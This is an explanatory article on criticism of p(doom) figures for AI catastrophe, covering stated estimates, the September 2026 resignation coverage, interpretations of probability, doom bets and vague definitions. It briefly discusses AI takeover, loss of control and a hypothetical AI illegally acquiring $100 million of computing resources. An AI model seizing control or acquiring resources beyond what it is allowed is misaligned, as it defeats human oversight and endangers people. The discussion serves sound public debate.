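# Criticism of Probability Estimates and Cost-Benefit Calculations of AI Catastrophe

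## What is p(doom), and why is it disputed?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. AI researchers, company heads and forecasters give such figures in interviews, surveys and social media posts. L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk writer and researcher, with popularizing it. For years it was shorthand, and partly a dark joke, on web forums such as LessWrong, whose users often attach percentages to their beliefs. Newspapers took it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. It reached a wider public in September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers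 routinely calculate the risk of human extinction.

### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if everyone survived it. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's people, but Europe recovered, so it was not an existential catastrophe. *Taboo P(doom)*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes the use of a single figure for both extinction and lasting loss without extinction. Extinction and disempowerment (humans still alive but no longer in charge) plausibly call for different precautions, and a person should assign them different probabilities.

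Most of the feared catastrophes involve AI that does not yet exist. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ, but the term generally refers to an AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work, such as a single system that could replace both an accountant and a programmer. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would argue better than the best lawyers and design better than the best engineers. The dispute over p(doom) is partly about whether that definition is clear enough to support a probability estimate.

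The "p" in p(doom) is a subjective probability, or credence, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes something. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow would consider 70 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays one pound if it rains. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* distinguishes credence from frequency. A p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom followed in a fifth of some set of past cases. It also does not mean that doom is inevitable, although the word "doom" suggests this.

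A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is the case. The chance of a wet street is modest on an average day and close to 1 given rain. Much confusion about p(doom) starts here. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040, a 20% chance of catastrophe if someone does, and no chance of catastrophe by AI otherwise. Then

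P(doom) = P(superintelligence) × P(doom given superintelligence) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The same person can honestly answer "20%" or "10%", depending on how she hears the question. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% in a post of October 2026, assuming somebody creates superintelligence. His figure therefore doesn't measure how likely superintelligence is. Estimates can also depend on what people do about the risk. A reader commenting on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay by Isaac King, observed that p(doom) under effective global regulation might be far lower than p(doom) if nobody acts, and that a bare number makes the risk look like a constant of physics.

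Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5. Similarly, a 10% chance that all of roughly 8 billion people die gives 800 million expected deaths. A 0.01% chance gives 800,000, so even small values of p(doom) matter in this calculation.

### The stated figures

Estimates of p(doom) circulating in 2026 span nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported both extremes in 2024. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects several of the higher estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed the estimates American readers were seeing in September 2026.

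| Who | Figure | For what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | under 0.01% | AI takes over or destroys humanity | TechRadar |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks | 10–20% | human extinction | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | around 20% | "p(doom)" | Axios |
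| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project | 70% (in 2023) | "AI doom" | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% (in 2023) | "p(doom)" | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "p(doom)" | Axios |

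TechRadar put Yampolskiy's estimate at 99.999999%, which adds four more nines. Even at 99.99%, his odds are 9,999 to 1, while LeCun's are at most 1 to 9,999, a difference of a factor of about a hundred million. Individuals' estimates also change over time. Hendrycks said in 2023 that his figure had been about 20% two years earlier. Group estimates tend to be near the lower end. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, and the economist Tim Harford, in his *Financial Times* column of 23 September 2026, cited automated forecasters that put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at under 5%.

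As the third column shows, most of the figures come without a date, and some of the people in the table never defined "doom". Another contributor to the book's collection of quotations offered 50% "given an undefined time period". In an earlier interview that Fortune reported, Hinton gave 10–20% as the chance that AI systems take control away from humans, which people might survive, but newspapers now mostly print it as the chance of extinction. At a 2024 question session with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, he gave over 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% as his all-things-considered view.

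### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) says he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI. Press accounts soon disagreed about what he had claimed, but HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reproduces his posts in English. In them, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no percentage there, nor in the longer passages that International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes from the thread.

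The percentage came from Hubinger, who replied publicly that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which means making such a system reliably act as people intend. In a follow-up, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stressed that this was one employee's view and not an official Anthropic estimate.

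News coverage soon merged the two statements. Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and date in its headline, although the article credits the figure to Hubinger and gives his ten-year timeframe. L'Express credited Coxon with an estimate of 10% in ten years, which has some basis but omits his condition. Three days after resigning, Coxon put the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10% if AI companies do not get things in check, according to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026).

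The confusion over dates matters because Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036, while "by 2030" leaves a little over four years. At a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years is about 4% by the end of 2030, and 10% by the end of 2030 would be about 22% over ten years. The headline therefore more than doubled his claim, though this is only a rough measure because Hubinger gave no yearly breakdown.

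Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views by the next day, Axios reported, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening colleagues for a briefing. Axios suggested that the figure shocked people because they compared a 10% p(doom) with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane, whereas inside a laboratory it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, shared the worry but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control rather than giving a number. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030,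 but accepted that many other risks of AI are real.

Hinton, the best-known holder of a p(doom), defends his figure but denies that anyone has a method for producing one. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that when the BBC asked him about Hubinger's claim, he said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be "very foolish" to assume 1%. But he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He had been blunter in a CNN interview quoted by Axios, saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" from gut feeling.

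Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's figure rested on neither science nor research, and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of the quarrel, gives Hinton's answer from a *Guardian* interview in October. Hinton said he was not predicting anything but wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, much as one might warn a passenger that a car has a 10% chance of overturning.

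Amodei, who had offered 25% a year earlier, objected in International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* that a single percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice". He said that on the right path the chance of something going wrong is very low, and on the wrong path it could be higher than the figures people quote. He declined to give an unconditional probability and described two conditional ones without putting a number on either.

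### What people use the numbers for

People most often use p(doom) to signal concern, as in Hinton's car example. The figure only has to be large enough to alarm, so it hardly matters whether he says 10% or 15%. Among people who work on AI risk, the term can also be a social signal. A summary posted under *Stop talking about p(doom)* calls it a polarising sign of ingroup membership.

A number used to rank priorities must also be comparable with numbers for other dangers. Kokotajlo and Hendrycks both signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". The statement contains no probability, but a figure like theirs is an obvious way to defend the ranking. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024, reposted 2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant that a 10%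 probability over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority for society, if one could trust the estimate.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe need the most justification when they are used to set policy. A government that restricts the open release of AI models because of a forecast burdens people who may not believe the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that it owes those people an explanation of where the probability came from. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as an aid to private decisions.

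### Three charges

Critics of p(doom) often conflate three complaints that need different answers. The first is that the numbers lack a clear meaning because the concepts behind them ("doom", "superintelligence", "loss of control") are unclear. The second is that the numbers are unreliable even where their meaning is clear. Jake Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public hears an expert estimate, yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. The third complaint is that exchanging percentages takes attention from conceptual questions that should come first, such as what would count as a superintelligence or which losses would be permanent.

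A worry closely related to displacement is that talk of extinction draws attention away from more concrete harms. Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, argued this in September 2026, using the example of a rogue AI seizing the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid. This criticism concerns which dangers get attention, so someone could accept it and still find the concept of superintelligence perfectly clear.

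An estimate can have a fairly clear meaning and still be open to the criticism that it is unreliable. Hubinger's "over 10% within the next decade" is an example. In September 2036 there will either be living humans or not, and if not, the only open question would be whether AI was the cause. But the post offers no calculation or record of past success that would show a reader why the figure is 10% rather than 1% or 40%.

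Hinton's most cautious estimate is hard to call overconfident, but it excludes almost nothing. In an interview reported by Fortune, he said the probability of AI systems taking control was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". It is also unclear what counts as taking control. If governments let AI systems run the banks, the power stations and the armies, and kept a right of veto that no official ever dared to use, readers would disagree about whether the systems had taken control, and no amount of forecasting skill would settle the question.

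Harford illustrates displacement with an example from outside AI, taken from Kees van der Heijden's book *Scenarios* (1996). Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers had forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. Harford allows that the forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but it could not help the planners because they had not thought seriously about what form that computing would take, and much of it was going to laptops and game consoles. He asks whether the ritual exchange of p(doom) figures is also a way of avoiding serious conversations about AI.

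## Can an event that has never happened have a probability?

Some critics argue that an unprecedented event, such as extinction by AI, can't have a probability. Whether they are right depends on what a probability is. Philosophers have given several answers, and p(doom) makes sense on only some of them.

### Frequencies, propensities and beliefs

On the frequency interpretation, a probability is a proportion of cases. If 520 of the 1,000 babies born in a town last year were boys, the probability that a baby born there was a boy is 0.52. This works badly for events that happen only once. If a coin is tossed once and then melted down, it landed heads in either all of its tosses or none, so its probability of heads was 1 or 0, however well balanced it was. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Interpretations of Probability*, 2002). Richard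 von Mises, who built a version of the frequency interpretation on infinite sequences of trials, wrote that the phrase "probability of death", when it refers to one person, "has no meaning at all for us".

Under strict frequentism, p(doom) is meaningless because humanity can die out only once. A patient's chance of surviving an operation and a candidate's chance of winning next month's election are meaningless for the same reason. Strict frequentism therefore rules out most of the probabilities people use in ordinary life, which is a good reason to doubt it.

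Extinction is also unusual because no one could observe it in their own past. Some authors think this makes the historical record misleadingly reassuring, much as interviewing only the survivors would make a war seem safer than it was. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it creates no such bias. Even if he is right, the historical record is weak evidence about a future with superintelligence, which has never existed before.

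On the propensity interpretation, a probability is a physical tendency of a situation to produce an outcome. Karl Popper developed this view in the 1950s to make sense of quantum mechanics, in which a particular radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within about 1,600 years. Popper tied propensities to repeatable experiments, but later philosophers such as Ronald Giere extended them to single events. On Giere's version, the world in 2026 might have a real tendency towards AI catastrophe, but nobody could measure its strength, because nobody can rerun the world from 2026 and count the results. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that this makes claims about single-case propensities untestable.

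Subjective probability, which is what people nearly always mean by p(doom), doesn't require an event to be repeatable. A person can be 10% confident that something unprecedented will happen, just as a voter can be 10% confident that a candidate will win an upcoming election. But this interpretation permits too much. In its most permissive form, developed by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, a person's credences only have to obey the rules of probability and change in a fixed way when new evidence arrives. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% and LeCun's of under 0.01% could both meet these requirements. An unprecedented event can therefore have a subjective probability, but that alone gives other people no reason to accept any particular person's estimate.

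### Where could a justified number come from?

The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds from symmetry, as with a die, or from statistics. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what fraction will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike any others to classify, such as a manufacturer's decision about whether to build a larger factory. Knight accepted that the manufacturer forms an estimate and acts on it, but argued that neither a calculation nor a table of past cases supports that estimate.

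The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern subjective probability, put a similar limit on his own theory. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the physicist David Deutsch, Walker says Savage distinguished small worlds, where it is possible to "look before you leap", from large worlds, where people have to deal with problems as they arise. Savage thought that choosing by credences and expected values was sensible only in small worlds. Walker gives high finance and the macroeconomy as examples of large worlds, and a world with superintelligence would surely be even larger.

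Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in AI as Normal Technology closely resembles Knight's. They see only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept a probability: by citing past cases, by deriving it from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. They think all three fail for AI catastrophe.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, who are the reference class. But everyone belongs to many classes. A man who wants to know his chance of living to 80 is male, a non-smoker and perhaps a philosophy professor, and the proportion who reach 80 differs between these groups. The natural advice, to use the class that reflects all the relevant evidence, is hard to apply because, as Hájek (2023) points out in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, it is unclear what counts as relevant without already appealing to probabilities.

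Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfectly correct and that the problem is one of degree. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Most species that ever lived are extinct, while no technology has yet ended humanity, so a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing among these classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of them is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

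A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the probability of catching a suspect that night at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is methodically searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel inside one of them. Scientists can also use theory to estimate the probability that an asteroid will cause a global catastrophe, which nobody has ever observed. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. They can also use nuclear test data and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture.

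This method works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies behave, and no comparable theory exists for these. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AGI. A reader commenting on their essay added that astronomers can calculate asteroid risk before anyone tries to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

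The remaining possible basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster's hunch must draw on past cases or some theory, even if the forecaster can't explain how, so it can't supply a basis where both are missing. An excellent record on elections would not persuade anyone to believe the same forecaster about an alien landing, and the same objection applies to a forecaster who cites that record to ask for trust on AI.

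They do not reject probabilities for unique events in principle, and they say that AI forecasts could in theory become reliable. Their argument therefore makes p(doom) a weaker basis for public policy, but not a meaningless number. It applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. Another commenter asked how, if the risk is so hard to estimate, the two can be confident that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", as their essay claims. Their partial answer is that whoever wants to limit other people's freedom bears the burden of proof. A reader can reject this political principle and still accept everything they say about forecasting.

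### Betting on the end of the world

Even if a credence needs no repeated cases, it must have some connection with behaviour, or a person could state any number without consequence. In 1926 the British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring beliefs by the bets people would accept, and de Finetti defined a credence as the fair price of a bet, like the 70 pence for the rain ticket. Ramsey also used bets to explain why credences should obey the rules of probability. Someone who pays 60 pence for a ticket on human extinction by 2100 and another 60 pence for a ticket on survival has spent £1.20 to receive exactly £1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

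Bets cannot measure a person's credence in human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. A ticket that pays £1 if everyone dies is worth nothing, even to a person who is certain that everyone will die. A man in Britain nonetheless placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining credence as the price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not anyone makes it. This definition can be applied to extinction, but it no longer tests whether people are sincere, which was the appeal of using bets.

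A better fix is for the optimist to pay first. Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks extinction by AI is fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017 under such a bet (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so the bet covers only extinction, and he would win even under a permanent AI dictatorship over living humans. He would also win, though he could hardly collect, if something other than AI killed everyone.

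Let q be the probability that the world ends before the deadline. Ignoring interest, the bet is fair when the money paid now equals the expected repayment:

100 = 200 × (1 − q), so q = 0.5.

Yudkowsky should accept if his q is above 50%, and Caplan should accept if his is below. But $100 in 2017 is worth more than $100 in 2030, even after inflation. If r is the yearly real interest rate (the rate after inflation), then over the roughly thirteen years of the bet:

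100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200 × (1 − q), so q = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

A pessimist with a q of 20% should therefore refuse the bet at a real interest rate of 2% and accept it at 4%. Inferring a bettor's credence from the bet requires knowing which interest rate the bettor assumed.

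The economist Scott Sumner raised a worse problem in a comment on Caplan's post: "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" Extinction cancels every debt, so Yudkowsky could have got the same protection from a bank loan. It also destroys every investment, so Caplan's $100 would have been no safer in bonds. Bonds would have given him an expected return of 100 × (1 + r)¹³ × (1 − q), against 200 × (1 − q) from the bet. The factor (1 − q) cancels, so only the interest rate matters. The break-even table therefore applies only to people who would otherwise spend the money now and who can't borrow elsewhere. Caplan recognized this and described the bet as primarily a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

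Yudkowsky cautioned that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he wrote that he wanted to exploit Caplan's luck by having him bet on survival.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second wager of the same kind. He paid Greg Colburn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Doubling money in under four years implies a real return of at least 19% a year. Many borrowers could get a cheaper loan from a bank, so the wager looks more like a public declaration than a way to profit from pessimism. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes an earlier bet, apparently with the same man, in which the optimist sent €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI and will receive €20,000 if the world survives 2027. A pessimist who wants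 the money to help prevent a catastrophe values it differently from one who wants to enjoy his last years.

Caplan argues that people who took AI doom seriously would be borrowing heavily, and says he has never met one who claimed to be. This argument has some force against the highest estimates, since a 70% chance of extinction within ten years would reduce the expected cost of a ten-year loan by more than eleven percentage points a year. But a 10% chance would reduce it by only about one point a year, which is too little to persuade a sensible person to go into debt. Someone can therefore be financially cautious and still have a p(doom) of 10%. The difficulties with betting make such a credence hard to measure, but they don't show that nobody has one.

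### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

Followers of Popper make a more radical objection, based on an argument in the preface to his *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which Vaden Masrani quotes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, since anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery would already have made it today. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and that there can be no science of history modelled on physics.

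In the interview with Walker, Deutsch gives the example of an energy forecaster in 1900, who could not have included nuclear power in a forecast because nobody yet knew that radioactivity could supply energy. Even if the forecaster had somehow learned of nuclear power, he would have gone wrong. He might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and so prevent global warming, because he could not have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed it. According to a summary in *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future*, Deutsch also considers it invalid to use probability when the outcome depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. AI catastrophe is such a case because it depends on whether researchers discover how to build superintelligence and how to control it.

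Max Daniel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replied to Masrani that AI forecasts differ from climate forecasts only in degree, so if unpredictability were a reason to ignore one, it would be a reason to ignore both. Masrani answered that climate scientists rely on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasters rely on trends such as the growth of computing power, which eventually stop. The distinction is sound, but it separates the two cases less cleanly than he suggests, because the warming in 2100 also depends on how much carbon people emit, and therefore on what they invent.

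Deutsch also concludes more from Popper's argument than it proves. The argument shows that nobody can describe a future discovery in detail, but it doesn't follow that nobody can say how likely a discovery is. A drug company can't describe a cure it hasn't found yet, but it can reasonably think success more likely for one disease than for another. Popper himself wrote that his argument was compatible with predicting that certain developments would take place under certain conditions.

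People who reject credences also need another way to make decisions. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani recommends proposing ideas, criticising them, and acting on whichever best survives, with more rounds of criticism for more important decisions. This is good advice for improving a plan, but a government has to decide how much effort AI risk deserves before the criticism is finished. It is hard to see how a government could judge how important a danger is without some view of how likely it is.

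The blogger Scott Alexander offers evidence against Deutsch's position in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. For example, Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, might give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. The impeachment would be a unique event that depends on what politicians think of next. Yet events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader would do better with the team's number than with a random one. If a critic insists that the number isn't really a probability, Alexander would call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

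Alexander also answers the complaint that giving a percentage implies knowledge the speaker lacks. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you suspect is biased without knowing in which direction. The figure describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. This is a good defence of stating a number, but Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need that evidence, and that there is too little of it for AI.

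Alexander's argument is weakest where he says that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should start at 50%. The starting figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides under six inches. But those same cubes have faces of under a quarter of a square foot, and if all face areas are equally likely, they make up only a quarter of the output. Similarly, treating "doom" and "no doom" as equally likely gives 50%, while treating extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither as equally likely gives a two-thirds chance of doom. Alexander doesn't rely on the 50%, since he thinks people know a good deal, for example that most technologies have not destroyed the world,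 but that AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. His own estimate for this century is 20%. The comparison with other technologies is a reason to prefer 20% to 0.0001%, but not to 5%.

### Will evidence ever settle the number?

People who start with different credences can come to agree if they see enough evidence. The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that this will not happen for AI catastrophe. It accepts subjective probability and calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would give roughly the same value from the available evidence. It argues that the risk of an asteroid impact is canonical in this sense but p(doom) is not.

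The argument uses Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose one astronomer is 10% confident that an asteroid will hit the Earth and another is 90% confident. They then see telescope data that is a thousand times more probable if the asteroid will hit than if it will miss. The first moves to 99.1% and the second to 99.99%, so their starting points hardly matter. Now suppose two people start out 10% and 90% confident that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. They move to 10.9% and 90.8%, almost as far apart as before.

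According to the essay, evidence about AI is mostly of this weak kind. Another year without a catastrophe fits a theory on which AI will eventually kill everyone about as well as a theory on which it won't. Some evidence may even drive people apart. If a new model finds a great many unknown security flaws in software, a follower of Yudkowsky may conclude that AI is outrunning human control. Someone who shares the outlook of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building AGI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, may see a useful warning that will prompt governments to act. (The author offers these as illustrations, and does not claim that either man has said so.)

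The estimate then depends mostly on the starting credences. An ideal reasoner would favour simpler theories, but a theory's simplicity depends on the language used to state it. "A misaligned system pursues its own goals" is short in Yudkowsky's vocabulary but might need a long translation into Bostrom's. A theorem limits how far two such reasoners can differ, based on the length of the translation between their languages. The limit can be very loose, since each bit of translation can double the gap in their odds, and twenty bits allow a factor of about a million.

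The mathematical result holds only if the likelihood ratio stays near 1, which the author mostly assumes rather than shows. He claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting credences intact, but that can't be right for everyone if those years included superintelligence. Someone who thought superintelligence would kill us soon after it arrived would have strong reason to revise that view. Earlier evidence may also help, because theories of AI risk often have implications for how systems will behave as they become more capable. The argument is strongest against theories on which AI behaves well until it takes over, because until then the record would look the same as if AI were safe.

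Strict frequentism and Deutsch's argument would, if sound, leave p(doom) without any value. The 2026 essay reaches a weaker conclusion, that each person can still have a credence but nobody can, for now, present 10% as the figure the evidence supports. The author proposes that people who disagree name an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and agree in advance on what it would mean. His example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom agreed on roughly how much such an event would raise the risk, their estimates would move closer together if it happened, or if years passed without it.

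## Can a probability mean anything if "superintelligence" and "doom" are undefined?

A person can assign a subjective probability to an event that has never happened, but still has to specify the event. Mathematically, a probability belongs to a definite set of possible outcomes. For example, the probability that a die lands on an even number is the probability of the set {2, 4, 6}. Rolling a "biggish" number has no probability until someone defines "biggish". The probability is 1/2 if 4 counts as biggish and 1/3 if it doesn't.

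Averaging the two answers gives 5/12, but that isn't the chance of anything that could happen to the die, because the weights in the average describe what the speaker might have meant by a word.

The word "doom" works in the same way. Call an outcome clear doom if it counts on every reasonable reading of the word, and borderline if it counts on some readings only. A person's truthful answers then run from

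P(clear doom) to P(clear doom) + P(borderline).

The width of this range is the probability of the borderline outcomes, so vagueness matters little when those are unlikely. Anyone who accepts the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts nearly all the probability of disaster on outcomes that clearly count as doom, so changing the definition would barely change their estimate. Vagueness matters far more for people who expect AI to leave survivors in a world that some would call ruined and others merely disappointing.

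### What p(doom) leaves open

A p(doom) figure on its own can leave unclear which outcome it covers, by when, under what conditions, and what role AI must play. Paul Christiano spoke only of a "meaningful risk" in September 2026, but he had earlier given separate probabilities for several outcomes, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays out. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later one by smarter systems that AI builds. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in some way within those ten years.

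Christiano's p(doom) could therefore be 20%, 22% or 46%. None of these is the probability of human extinction, since hundreds of millions of people could survive the death of "most humans". Only half of his 22% for takeover covers cases where most people die of it within the ten years. Published reports rarely keep such distinctions. On a podcast he put the risk of a takeover that kills much or most of humanity at perhaps 10–20%, but Al-Sibai's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gives only the top of that range.

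His ten years begin when somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so the period his 20% covers has no fixed end date. Hubinger's decade ends in September 2036, regardless of what anyone has built by then. Comparing the two estimates requires estimating when such AI will arrive.

Some catastrophes would be hard to date even afterwards. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. Only its inner circle knows that it can't be overthrown. Suppose it seizes power in 2035 and the public learns this in 2060. Greaves would prefer to say that the catastrophe happened in 2035 and that the discovery was only evidence of it. But someone who checked the forecasts in 2040, while a resistance movement still had hope, would have recorded that no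 catastrophe had occurred.

People also disagree about which deaths to blame on AI. Christiano's 9 points for other causes cover wars that result directly from building AI or break out during the rapid change soon afterwards. If two nuclear powers fought over AI chip factories, some historians would call it an AI catastrophe and others a nuclear war. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay criticising the book, gives 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and about 8% for AI being the means to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The essay uses "p(doom)" for the 2.6% only. A reader who took the term to cover every catastrophe involving AI would want the sum, about four times as large.

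### Does superintelligence need a definition?

Most estimates treat superintelligence as a condition and doom as the outcome, so a vague definition of superintelligence makes it unclear when the estimate applies. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses the term for AI that surpasses human intelligence, which is a much lower bar than being far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

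Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI passes the lower bar this century and a 20% chance that it passes the higher one. She also thinks that only AI past the higher bar could cause an existential catastrophe, and that the overall chance of this is 10%. Then

P(doom given superintelligence, lower bar) = 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 20%

P(doom given superintelligence, higher bar) = 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 50%.

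Irving's 50%, which assumes that somebody creates superintelligence, could therefore reflect great pessimism or just a demanding definition.

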